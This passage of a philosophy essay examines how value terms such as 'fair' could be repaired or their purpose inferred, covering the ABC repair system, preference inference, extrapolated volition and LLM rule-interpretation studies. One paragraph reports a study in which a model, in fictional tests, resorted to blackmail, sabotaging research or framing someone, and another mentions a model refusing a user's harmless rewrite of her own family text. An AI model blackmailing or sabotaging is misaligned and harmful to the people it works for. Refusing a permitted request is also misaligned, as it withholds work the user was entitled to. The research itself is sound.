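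Genealogy requires judgement at several points, as "fair" shows. A story about fairness might start with people who have to accept decisions about themselves and fear that others will blame them for things they didn't do, which leads naturally to equal error rates. Another might start with people who have to act on warnings about strangers and want every warning to be equally reliable, which leads to equal precision. Both needs are basic and widespread, so whoever tells the story has to choose where it begins. They also have to decide which historical changes were improvements and which were distortions, and whether the resulting purpose is still worth serving.

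### What a record of use could show

Suppose the court had a complete record of how people have used "fair", including who said it, about what, and what happened next. A researcher might use it to establish the word's etiological function, since what kept the word in use is a matter of historical fact. She would have the difficult task of showing that the word survived because of a particular effect and not merely alongside it, but she wouldn't have to decide whether the effect was good. The record could also show a system function, once somebody had specified the system and the capacity.

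Kazankov's account requires her to know what people would do if their concerns changed. She might learn this by asking them, or by finding groups that lost a concern and seeing whether they dropped the word. For a concern-relative function, she would also need to know which concerns people would endorse on reflection. Their past words and actions are evidence of this, but most of them have never done that reflection.

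If a word's function is normative, the record could show what effects the word has but not which of them give people good reason to use it. Suppose calling scores "fair" has led courts to detain fewer harmless people. This supports a view about the word's normative function only if we add the premise that detaining fewer harmless people matters. A program could find the most common opinion in the record about what matters, but to treat that opinion as correct, it would need the further premise that the majority is a reliable guide.

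## Programs that repair concepts, and what they must be told

Even a complete record of how people have used "fair" would not show which of the word's effects matter. Users of existing programs that repair concepts have to supply this information in some form. The ABC repair system, developed at the University of Edinburgh, takes it as a list of which statements must come out true and which must come out false.

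### How the ABC system works

*Signature Entrenchment and Conceptual Changes in Automated Theory Repair* (Li, Bundy and Philalithis, 2022) describes a system that combines abduction, belief revision and conceptual change. Abduction adds assumptions that would explain an observation, belief revision removes or restricts assumptions that conflict with an observation, and conceptual change alters the theory's vocabulary.

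The user provides a theory and a preferred structure. The theory consists of facts and if-then rules in Datalog, a logical language simple enough for a program to determine in every case whether a statement follows. The preferred structure consists of two lists of statements about particular things, one of truths and one of falsehoods. The lists need not be complete. The program then looks for two kinds of fault:

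- Incompatibility: the theory implies a statement on the false list.
- Insufficiency: the theory fails to imply a statement on the true list.

To remove an incompatibility, the program breaks one step in each derivation of the unwanted statement. To remove an insufficiency, it makes a failed step succeed. It can do either by changing the theory's sentences or by changing its vocabulary:

| What changes | To block a conclusion | To reach a conclusion |
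|---|---|---|
| Sentences | delete a fact or rule, or add a condition to a rule | add a fact or rule, or remove a condition from a rule |
| Vocabulary | rename a term in one place, give it an extra argument, or change a name | merge two terms or names, remove an argument, or put a variable in place of a name |

An argument is a place in a term to be filled in. "Mum", for example, has one place for a mother and one for a child.

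In Li and colleagues' bird example, the theory is that penguins and seagulls are birds, birds fly and have feathers, Tweety is a penguin, and Jonathan is a seagull. According to the preferred structure, both have feathers but only Jonathan flies. The theory is faulty because it implies that Tweety flies. If "penguins are birds" were deleted, the theory would no longer imply that Tweety has feathers, and if "birds fly" were deleted, it would no longer imply that Jonathan flies.

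The program can split "bird" instead. It replaces "bird" in the rule "birds fly" with a new term, "flying bird", and adds a rule that seagulls are flying birds. Penguins are still birds and still have feathers, but the theory no longer implies that they fly.

In another example, Lily and Anna are both Victor's mum, and a rule allows each child only one. The theory therefore implies that Lily and Anna are the same person. The repair gives "mum" a third argument for the kind of mother, so that Lily is Victor's birth mother and Anna his stepmother. The one-mum rule now covers only birth mothers, while the rule that a mother and her child belong to the same family covers both kinds. Li and colleagues point out that deleting the old concept and adding a new one would instead lose every fact about who is whose mum.

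People supply the words "birth" and "step". The program has no information about what its new symbols mean, so it calls them "dummyConst1" and "dummyConst2" (Chan, Li and Bundy, 2023, *An Overview of Using Large Language Models for the Symbol Grounding Task*). The user then names them, possibly from a language model's suggestions. Chan and colleagues warn that many repaired theories may be consistent but make no sense.

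### Choosing among many repairs

Gärdenfors's database about the swan had four smallest repairs, each of which deleted one entry. *Representational change is integral to reasoning* (Bundy and Li, 2023) reports that ABC finds 39 repairs for a version of the same example. Bundy and Li prefer one that belief revision alone can't produce. It adds an argument to "European" that distinguishes belonging to a European variety from living in Europe. A black swan in a German zoo is European only in the second sense.

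This is a good reason to let programs change vocabulary, but it also means somebody has to choose among far more repairs. Urbonas, Bundy and colleagues, in *The Use of Max-Sat for Optimal Choice of Automated Theory Repairs*, look for ways to discard the worse ones. Li and colleagues want a repair that satisfies the preferred structure, makes no unnecessary change and is intuitive. The program can check the first two conditions but not the third, so they rank repairs by a score they hope will favour intuitive ones.

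The score measures how entrenched each term is. Terms that occur in the preferred structure get the maximum of 1. For any other term, let d be the number of rules on the shortest path from it to a term in the preferred structure, and let m be the largest such distance in the theory. Then:

entrenchment = 1 − d/(m + 1)

A term with no path to the preferred structure scores 1/(m + 2), the lowest possible score. The program prioritizes changing the least entrenched term involved in a fault. In the bird example, "bird" scores 0.5 and "fly" scores 1, so the program splits "bird". It could also have satisfied the preferred structure by splitting "fly", so that penguins fly in some abnormal sense, but Li and colleagues rightly consider that a bad repair.

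Their married-women example has two rules: a woman who had a husband is a married woman, and a married woman is not divorced. Leticia had a husband and Flor has one. In the preferred structure, "Flor is not divorced" is true and "Leticia is not divorced" is false. The theory gets both wrong, since it derives that Leticia is not divorced and can't derive anything about Flor.

"Not divorced" occurs in the preferred structure and scores 1. "Married woman" is one rule away and scores 0.67, and "had a husband" is two rules away and scores 0.33. The program therefore changes the first rule to say that a woman who *has* a husband is a married woman, which removes both faults. Replacing "married woman" with "has a husband" in the second rule would also satisfy the preferred structure, but the theory would still imply that Leticia is married.

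The right repair comes first here only because the preferred structure omits the fact that Leticia had a husband. The preferred structure in the bird example includes equally plain facts, such as that Tweety is a penguin. If we add the fact about Leticia, "had a husband" scores 1 and "married woman" falls to 0.5, so the ranking favours the bad repair. Nobody disputes that fact, and it has no bearing on what "married" means.

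Arguments have their own score, the number of different individuals that the theory puts in that argument's place. The repaired theory of motherhood has three mothers, three children and two kinds of motherhood, so if the program has to drop one argument, it drops the kind. Li and colleagues reason that this loses the least information, because someone guessing the missing entry would be right half the time instead of a third of the time. But a distinction with only two values always scores low, even one as important as that between a birth mother and a stepmother, which can decide who inherits a house.

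The evidence that these scores favour intuitive repairs is thin. Li and colleagues tried them on a few small theories adapted from the research literature, and judged for themselves which repairs were intuitive. One theory counted only birth parents as family, although the preferred structure included a step-parent. On argument entrenchment, where lower is better, widening the rule to all parents scored 0, relabelling the step-parent as a birth parent scored 1, and abolishing the distinction scored 2, which is the order they wanted. They did not test the scores against other people's judgements, and they call doing so their most pressing next step.

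Even the system's developers don't always choose the same repair. In their version of the bird example, Bundy and Li prefer to give "bird" an extra argument (normal or abnormal), because the split they consider leaves flying birds outside "bird" and so requires a second rule about feathers. Li and colleagues' split avoids the second rule by keeping seagulls under both terms. The scores can't be used to decide which approach is better, because they aren't comparable between terms and arguments.

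### Revising a hierarchy of concepts

The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 1992 that theories of belief revision can't represent scientific revolutions, because a revolution rearranges a whole system of concepts. Bozdag and De Benedetto respond in *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge* (2022) by applying a version of AGM to such systems. They represent a system as concepts and objects joined by links, such as "a whale is a kind of mammal" or "lungs are part of a mammal". The links between kinds are consistent if they form a tree, with a single concept at the top and one route up to it from every other concept.

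To revise a system, one first adds the new information and any links that follow from it. If the result isn't a tree, one finds the largest parts that are trees, prefers those that contain the new information, and keeps what the most preferred parts have in common. Sometimes that isn't a tree either, and one repeats the last step. The largest parts correspond to AGM's remainders, and the preference among them to its selection function.

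In one example, orcas are whales and whales are mammals, and then somebody adds that orcas are fish. The revision removes the link between orcas and whales. It also removes the link between whales and mammals, which nobody had questioned, because fish and mammals have no common concept above them and a tree can't have two tops. Bozdag and De Benedetto compare this loss to the knowledge scientists lose in a revolution, but add that a weaker definition allowing separate trees would avoid it. Neither AGM's recovery postulate nor the Levi identity holds for their operations. Bozdag and De Benedetto accept this because they do not regard minimal change as overriding in science.

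The method needs a preference ordering, which they deliberately leave arbitrary. They suggest it could reflect empirical support, simplicity or commitment to a theory's core, depending on one's view of science. For a value term, the choice of ordering would include most of what people disagree about.

They also leave out the most radical change on Thagard's list, a change in the principle that organises the whole hierarchy. Darwin's revolution led biologists to classify species by descent instead of by form. A diagram of the links could look the same before and after such a change, because the change is in the meaning of "is a kind of". A change in what "fair" is for might not show in the diagram either, since the court could keep every link between "fair" and its other terms while sorting scores by a different question.

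### Carrying a goal over to a new model of the world

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an artificial agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world. If it adopts a better model, the goal may no longer be well defined. An agent might have to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms, and then switch to a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms.

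His method translates each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, and gives the new state the average value of those old states. It chooses the translation that lets each model simulate the other as accurately as possible, so that matching states produce similar observations and the same action leads from matching states to matching states. It does this by minimising a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

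In de Blanc's example, an agent's goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four locations. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five locations. The best translation that his program found matches the two ends with the old ends, the second location with the old second and the fourth with the old third. It divides the middle location about equally between the old second and third. The new right-hand end gets a value of 1 and the other locations get 0, so the agent goes to the right-hand end, as one would want.

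The result is less clear if the goal was the third of the four locations. The same translation gives a value of 1 to the fourth of the five locations and about 0.5 to the third. That is right if the programmer wanted the agent one step from the right-hand end, but wrong if she wanted it at the lamp, two steps from the left-hand end. Both descriptions matched the same location in the old corridor. The method compares only the structure of the two models, and neither model includes her reason for choosing the location.

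De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes that a goal could start as a specification that the agent matches to objects in the model it learns. A programmer could then specify a location under a lamp, but she would have to know that the lamp was what mattered.

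### What newer programs hold fixed

Much recent work still repairs sentences and leaves the vocabulary alone. An ontology is a formal description of the concepts in some field. Zendron and Peñaloza (2025) define a repair of an ontology as a largest part of it that does not imply the error, which is the same idea as AGM's remainder. Kriegel (2025) treats the ontology as fixed and repairs the data, the reverse of what ABC does. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) accepts a repair to a logical specification only if it preserves the vocabulary, which rules out splitting "bird".

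Two other projects are closer to ABC. Ozaki and Ribeiro, in *Model Change for Description Logic Concepts*, revise a formal concept to fit given cases, and argue that this is not simply a combination of removing some cases and admitting others. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses positive and negative sample plans to repair descriptions of what actions do, and a language model to favour repairs that make sense. In both, somebody provides the cases. A survey, *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), likewise says that ontologies in general can make a system's goals explicit and easy to check, but cannot determine which values it should adopt.

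### A preferred structure for "fair"

The court that uses risk scores both for detention and for offering help could use ABC to repair "fair". Suppose its judges consider three scores, each of which satisfies two of the three rules, and reach these verdicts:

| Score | Equal in both groups | May the court use it for detention? | For offering help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | precision, false negative rates | no | yes |
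| Two | false positive rates, false negative rates | yes | no |
| Three | precision, false positive rates | no | no verdict |

Under the court's theory, a score is fair if all three quantities are equal, and the court may use a fair score for either purpose. The theory also records which quantities are equal for each score. Without any verdicts, ABC would find no fault in this theory, because it implies nothing false and only fails to imply that any of the scores is fair. The conflict between the rules becomes a fault only when the judges insist that the court may use some of these scores.

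With the verdicts as the preferred structure, ABC's operations allow the following repair:

1. The theory does not imply that the court may use Score One for offering help. Removing equal false positive rates from the conditions for "fair" makes Score One fair.
2. The theory now implies that the court may use Score One for detention, which the judges rejected. Replacing "fair" with a new term in the rule about detention blocks this.
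3. No score satisfies the new term yet, so the theory can't show that the court may use Score Two for detention. Adding a rule that a score satisfies the new term if both its error rates are equal removes this last fault.

The old word now applies to offers of help, and the new term applies to detention. A conceptual engineer might recommend the same split after considering which errors do the most harm, but the program could reach it without any information about harm. The result depends heavily on the choice of cases. Without the verdict on Score Three, the new term could have required only equal false positive rates, because the first two scores both have equal false negative rates.

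ABC could also remove the faults by adding two bare facts, that the court may use Score One for offering help and Score Two for detention. This repair fits every verdict but gives no guidance on a fourth score, so somebody would have to reject the repair.

The entrenchment score identifies "fair" as the word to change only if the judges write the preferred structure as verdicts about use and also list the statistical facts as beyond dispute. "Fair" then has the lowest score, 0.5. If they write their verdicts as "Score One is fair", the word gets the maximum score, which counts against changing it. If they write verdicts about use, as in the table, but don't list the statistical facts, "fair" scores 0.67 in the original theory and "equal precision" scores 0.33, which favours changing the statistical terms.

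### Has the program recovered a purpose?

Li and colleagues treat the preferred structure as "reliable by definition" and leave cases where it needs revision for future work. If the judges had given the opposite verdicts on detention and help, the program could have built the opposite concepts just as easily. Bundy and Li describe a student project from 2016 that made use of this by giving the program correct arithmetic as its starting theory and pupils' wrong answers as its preferred structure. The program "repaired" the arithmetic until the arithmetic gave those answers, and the repairs showed what the pupils had misunderstood.

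This is useful for a teacher but worrying for a court whose judges may be prejudiced or careless. Li and Bundy write in *An overview of the ABC Repair System for Datalog-like Theories* that the program first checks whether the preferred structure contradicts itself. That check wouldn't catch a judge who approved a score for one town and rejected an identical score for another. The program could satisfy both verdicts by splitting "fair" into two terms, one for each town. The formal model of reflective equilibrium at least allows a verdict that doesn't fit to be dropped.

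The program also never receives the judges' reason for rejecting Score One for detention, which was to protect harmless people in the group with the higher false positive rate. A judge who cared only about avoiding protests could have given the same verdicts, and the program would have built the same concept for her. The two purposes would call for different verdicts on a score whose errors the public never heard about. So the judges supplied whatever purpose the concept serves through their verdicts, and the program found a rule to fit those verdicts.

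A defender of the program can answer that human repairers also start from cases. Bundy and Li cite Euler's claim that a polyhedron's vertices minus its edges plus its faces always equal 2 (for a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2). Neither Euler nor Cauchy, who thought he had proved the claim, had a formal definition of a polyhedron, and both generalised from the solids they knew. Judges who can classify scores but can't say what "fair" is for are in much the same position, and they may learn something new about their own concept from a program that turns their verdicts into a general rule.

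I think this answer is right about where repair begins, but people can also change their verdict on a case later. For a cube with a cube-shaped hole inside it, Euler's sum is 4. Mathematicians could accept this object as a counterexample, or they could save the formula by defining a polyhedron as a surface, which reclassifies the object as two nested cubes, each with a sum of 2. Bundy and Li think a version of ABC with a richer logic could reproduce such moves, but its user would still have to decide which statements to hold fixed.

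People can also look for new cases to test a proposed rule, and a program could do more of this than ABC does now. Bundy and Li hope to extend the preferred structure so that it can separate rival repairs, much as a teacher sets another problem to find out which mistake a pupil is making. A program could detect that the verdicts on Scores One and Two leave the role of false negatives open, and present Score Three to the judges. If the judges disagreed, the program would have found where their purposes differ, but it would have no way to choose between them. The benefactor who left her money to promote liberty can't answer questions, so her trustees would have to find her verdicts in what she said and wrote.

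## Can a procedure work out a term's purpose from how it was used?

Executors, judges and historians often work out what people wanted from what they said and did, and trustees who have to promote liberty for a dead benefactor could do the same. Suppose she wrote to the local newspaper whenever the police held somebody without charge, gave liberty as her reason each time, and never used the word about money. The trustees would then have good evidence of what her gift was for, even though she never stated its purpose. Users of ABC have to supply the purpose in advance through their lists of verdicts, but nobody would have to if a program could make the same inference as the trustees.

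### What past use can show

*Speaking of Language* (2026) discusses whether a hypothetical rule banning vehicles from a park covers skateboards, wheelchairs and ambulances. Suppose the wardens have fined motorcyclists and van drivers, let ambulances through, and refunded a fine to a man in a motorised wheelchair after he complained. These decisions suggest that the rule is meant to protect people on foot from fast traffic. They also help us judge whether it covers electric scooters, which the council had never heard of when it made the rule.

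The refund is especially useful evidence because a warden who accepts a correction shows that he thinks the fine was a mistake, while the fine alone shows only what he did. Stated reasons also help. If one warden mentions noise and another mentions safety, they will disagree about a silent electric car even if they have agreed about every vehicle so far.

Courts routinely rely on such records. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) gives the example of an American rule that let the government restrict speech that created a "clear and present danger". The phrase means little apart from the cases that judges decided under it. The Supreme Court later changed the test to "imminent lawless action", so the record also contains a repair that lawyers came to accept. But many American judges prefer to start from the ordinary meaning of a text and would object to treating the record mainly as evidence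 of purpose.

### Why behaviour fits almost any purpose

Inferring a purpose is harder when people make mistakes, because one has to work out which uses were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that one can't do this from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a goal, R, and a planner, p, which turns the goal into behaviour and includes all her biases and errors. Her policy, π, is what she would do in every possible situation. A goal and a planner fit her behaviour if p(R) = π.

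For any behaviour and any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that goal. This is proved by a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the goal is. More observation doesn't help, because the theorem assumes that the program already has a complete description of what the person would do. That includes what she would say if asked about her goal, since speaking is behaviour too.

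To see how this affects a value term, suppose a court's clerks have judged four risk scores:

| Score | False positive rates in the two groups | Day | The clerks' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | equal | quiet | fair |
| X | unequal | quiet | unfair |
| Y | equal | busy | fair |
| Z | unequal | busy | fair |

Most people would guess that the clerks use "fair" to protect harmless defendants from unequal risks, and that they were careless about Z. But other explanations fit the verdicts equally well:

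| What "fair" is for | How the clerks use it |
|---|---|
| Giving harmless people equal risks | correctly on quiet days, but on busy days they approve everything |
| Approving equal rates on quiet days and anything on busy days | perfectly |
| Nothing | they give these verdicts out of habit |
| Avoiding exactly the verdicts they gave | they fail every time |
| Giving harmless people unequal risks | they choose the wrong word on quiet days, and on busy days they approve everything |

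When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show why that fails here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Applying a planner to a goal takes only a short instruction, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour it generates. Three of the explanations are that the clerks use the word perfectly, that they use it out of habit, and that they fail every time. Each restates the behaviour with an instruction or two added, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The explanation with the opposite purpose is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only reverses both the goal and the planner.

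The sensible explanation also has to specify which verdicts were mistakes, which takes extra information. For real people, it can take a great deal. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that a reasonable account of someone's goals and errors is more complex than the silly ones. Their result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language that makes any chosen explanation short.

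### Assumptions that would help

People do work out one another's goals, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't provide these, but they can be quite modest. Four would help with the clerks:

- People keep a word because it does something for them. This rules out the explanation on which "fair" is for nothing.
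- They use it correctly more often than not. This rules out the opposite purpose, on which they got three of the four scores wrong, and the purpose at which they always fail.
- The purpose of a word doesn't change with the day's workload. This rules out the purpose that the clerks serve perfectly.
- What people say after checking the facts counts for more than what they said in a hurry.

The last assumption also helps with a more serious rival explanation. Perhaps the clerks knew that Z had unequal error rates, but accepted it because rejecting it would have left dozens of people waiting in cells. In that case they care about delay as well as equal risks, and Z was a compromise. On a quiet day, the court could show them Z's error rates. If they withdraw their verdict, it was probably a mistake, and if they say they would do the same again, it was probably a compromise.

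None of these assumptions implies that fairness is about error rates rather than precision. A program could therefore use them without favoring ProPublica's position or Northpointe's, which answers part of the worry that somebody must decide what matters before the program starts. The theorem rules out inference without assumptions, so it doesn't apply to a program that starts from assumptions both sides accept.

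The two sides may still disagree about what counts as a mistake. A clerk might withdraw her verdict because her manager was in the room, or stand by it because she had invented a good excuse for it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. If a clerk drops the demand for equal error rates after a talk by Northpointe, ProPublica could say that a clever speaker had confused her. If a program always counted the later verdict as the correct one, its result would depend on who spoke to the clerk last.

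Looking inside the person might provide better evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with an excellent hand. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have judged from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. If she were a program, one could read which calculation she made. But this works only if the variable labelled "probability of winning" really represents that, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain.

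### What people would want on reflection

Another approach is to ask what people would want if they were better informed. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed this as the aim of a very powerful AI system. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without getting him the diamond he wants. Yudkowsky wanted the system to work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. It should then act where their wishes agree. Arbital's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, likewise limits the system's aim to what most existing people would predictably want.

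Yudkowsky also describes three ways this can go wrong. The result may be unpredictable (spread), the person's wishes may contradict each other (muddle), or the result may be so far from her present views that she could hardly recognise it (distance). When spread and muddle are too great, the system should ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. He would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

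These are sensible precautions for repairing a word. Suppose the benefactor named a prisoners' charity that has since closed. She would readily agree to support a similar one, so the distance is short. The distance is much longer if the trustees claim that years of philosophy would have persuaded her that liberty means a steady income. Yudkowsky thinks that one person helping another shouldn't go beyond what she would readily accept, because people are bad at predicting what others would accept and too fond of interfering for others' good. By that standard, the trustees should fund the similar charity and not provide the income.

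The proposal still needs a definite procedure for extrapolating, and Joe Carlsmith (2021) doubts that any one procedure can be singled out as the right one. *On the limits of idealized values* examines the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of her would value. Even giving her all the facts may not be neutral. Suppose an altruist learns that a certain novel, which contains no false statements, reliably turns its readers into egoists. Before reading it, she would call this brainwashing, but afterwards she would think the novel had opened her eyes. The order in which she reads things might also affect what she ends up valuing. And the facts don't determine how she should weigh a simple principle against a strong intuition. Beisbart and colleagues met the same problem when they chose the weights in their model.

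Letting her choose the procedure herself may not solve the problem, because she may be torn about that too, and she can make mistakes about how to reflect just as she can about anything else. Appealing to the procedure she would choose after reflecting properly is circular, like a committee trying to choose a voting system by using the best voting system. Her approving of the procedure afterwards isn't enough either. Carlsmith objects that such self-ratification is too easy to get, and a good brainwasher could arrange it.

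This is a problem for Queloz as well, since he defines a concept's function by the concerns its users would endorse on reflection. It matters less to the trustees, who want to know what one woman would have accepted. They may be able to tell from her letters, without a theory of ideal reflection. Carlsmith also allows that different procedures might give many of the same answers. The benefactor, for example, would still oppose arrests without cause after almost any way of informing her. A program could try many procedures and act only on the answers they all give, which would resemble Rescher and Manor's inevitable consequences. With "fair", though, the procedures seem most likely to give different answers about whether to choose equal error rates or equal precision, and that is the choice the court needs help with.

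### Do language models share our assumptions?

Language models learn from text in which people explain one another's purposes and point out one another's mistakes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests that models have learned what words mean from public use. If so, a model might have acquired the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe without anyone writing them down. This is consistent with the theorem, since the assumptions would still come from people. They would come from millions of people instead of one consultant, which is an advantage. But a mechanical procedure in the sense used here works from stated inputs, and these assumptions would be hidden in the model, where nobody could easily read them.

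Different models also seem to acquire different assumptions. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five open models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two, including a rule that a response should show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, this happened in over 85%. Newer models might agree more, but He and colleagues argue that the wording leaves room for several reasonable readings.

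They then told the models how to interpret five of the most disputed rules, which usually reduced the disagreement. One instruction was to read a rule narrowly, which they compare to following its text, and another was to read it broadly, which they compare to following its purpose. Without instructions, all five models leaned towards broad readings. This is weak evidence that the models interpret rules by their purpose, because a purpose can narrow a rule as easily as broaden it. For example, the broadest reading of "no vehicles in the park" would exclude an ambulance that the rule's purpose would allow.

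He and colleagues also built a program that repairs ambiguous rules. A second model judges each proposed wording under twelve methods of interpretation, and in one version of the program the proposed wording gets this reward:

reward = (1 − β) × agreement between the methods + β × closeness to the old wording

This is a form of minimal change that counts letters, and β sets their weight. The repairs greatly reduced disagreement. For example, the program changed an instruction to "respect everyone's privacy" and several other rights into one to "not infringe upon" them, and average disagreement fell from 0.345 to 0.096, where 0 means all twelve methods agree. Most of the seven people who compared the old and new versions saw no substantial change in meaning.

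The new wording removes a pointless dispute over whether a model that helps a user write a shopping list "respects" privacy, since it infringes nobody's. But the new wording may also lose something. If the user mentions that he plans to read his wife's messages, a model that says nothing about it might still satisfy the new rule. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the rule was for. The reward doesn't measure whether a repaired rule fits that purpose, and it would be just as high if all twelve methods misread the rule in the same way. He et al. acknowledge that agreement doesn't guarantee that a repaired rule matches the rulemaker's intent.

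### Finding conflicts between principles

Models are more clearly useful for finding where a set of principles needs repair. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values and gave them to twelve models from four companies. The models' responses diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of these requests. Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the company's published specification of how its models should behave. All five failed this check in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of the cases where they disagreed least.

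Some of these failures came from conflicts in the specification. Under one principle, the models must assume that users have good intentions, while others restrict dangerous help. If a request could come from a researcher or from someone who means harm, helping may break the safety rules and refusing may break the rule about good intentions. The models are in a similar position to the court with three rules of fairness, although they still have to respond.

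Three models, including one of the five from OpenAI, judged compliance, and each pair agreed in only about 68% to 77% of cases. In one case, a user asked for her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in slang and emojis, and a model refused. One judge defended the refusal because the specification allows a conscientious employee to push back against requests that are bad for the user. Another objected that the specification lets users transform their own material. Such disagreements show the specification's writers which rules to examine, but the writers still have to decide what the rule about users' own material was meant to protect.

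### Training on verdicts and training on reasons

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that a model can learn something from reasons that it doesn't learn from correct verdicts alone. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional tests in which a model can pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving properly in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the responses in the training examples also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

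Kutasov and colleagues' best training set was quite unlike the tests. In its examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. This set did as well as the largest set of test-like examples while using about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also behaved better in a broader assessment. The quality of the advice was crucial. When they skipped the last preparation step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the rate was 19%.

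One would expect this if verdicts leave open how to behave in new situations and reasons narrow the possibilities. But the better responses may have differed from the others in more than their reasons, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. The reasons also reflected a constitution that people at Anthropic had written. So the experiment supports the view that a model can apply a purpose it has been taught, but it didn't test whether a model can discover one.

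Two other projects from 2026 divide the task in a similar way. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason about principles they are given only when they answer. On principles left out of training, the trained models' responses won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with responses from models that only had the principles in their instructions. These comparisons measure how well a model follows a principle it is given.

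*MAC* (2026) works in the other direction, from a few examples to written rules. One model applies the current rules, another examines the errors, and others write or edit rules to correct them. This is close to what ABC does, but in ordinary language, and it also depends on the examples being right. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) distinguishes optimising for a fixed objective from reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their judgements as well as their principles.

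### A test for purpose

A model could correctly predict which repair people will endorse for "fair" by inferring what they use the word for, or only by extrapolating from the verdicts they tend to give. Telling these apart requires two groups who have given the same verdicts for different purposes.

Researchers could create such groups. They would invent a word, so that the model couldn't rely on what it had read about fairness, and ask volunteers to use it while acting as judges in an imaginary court. One group would aim to protect harmless defendants from unequal risks, and the other to avoid protests. In every early case, the scores with unequal false positive rates would also cause protests, so both groups would reject them. The volunteers would sometimes have to decide in a hurry, so that they made some mistakes. The model would see their verdicts, the reasons they gave and the corrections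 they accepted, but not their aims.

The researchers would then change the situation: the court seals its records, so the public never hears about errors, and equal false positive rates now cost money. The model would have to propose a new rule for each group. If it had learned only from the verdicts, it would propose the same rule for both. If it had worked out each group's purpose, it would keep equal rates for the first group and drop them for the second.

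The researchers should also run the test without the reasons and corrections. The two records would then differ only by chance, so the correct answer would be that the groups can't be told apart. If the model confidently recommends equal rates for both, it is probably relying on an assumption about what courts should care about. Even if that assumption is admirable, it would lead the model to misreport what the second group wanted.

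A harder version would let people misjudge their own interests. The volunteers would choose between two new rules, one of which looks better but turns out after a few rounds to defeat their aim. To predict verdicts, a model would only need to foresee their first choice. If it also understood their aim, it should be able to predict, before they chose, which choice they would regret. The researchers would have to keep examples of such regret out of its training data, or it could succeed by learning how people usually change their minds.

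Passing the test would be good evidence that a model can recover a purpose when people have one and leave an honest record of it. The trustees could reasonably use such a model to read the benefactor's letters. For "fair", the model might find that people who use the word are divided between the court's two purposes, and that supporters of one are more likely to keep to it after hearing the other side. The judges would still have to decide whether that is a good reason to adopt that purpose.
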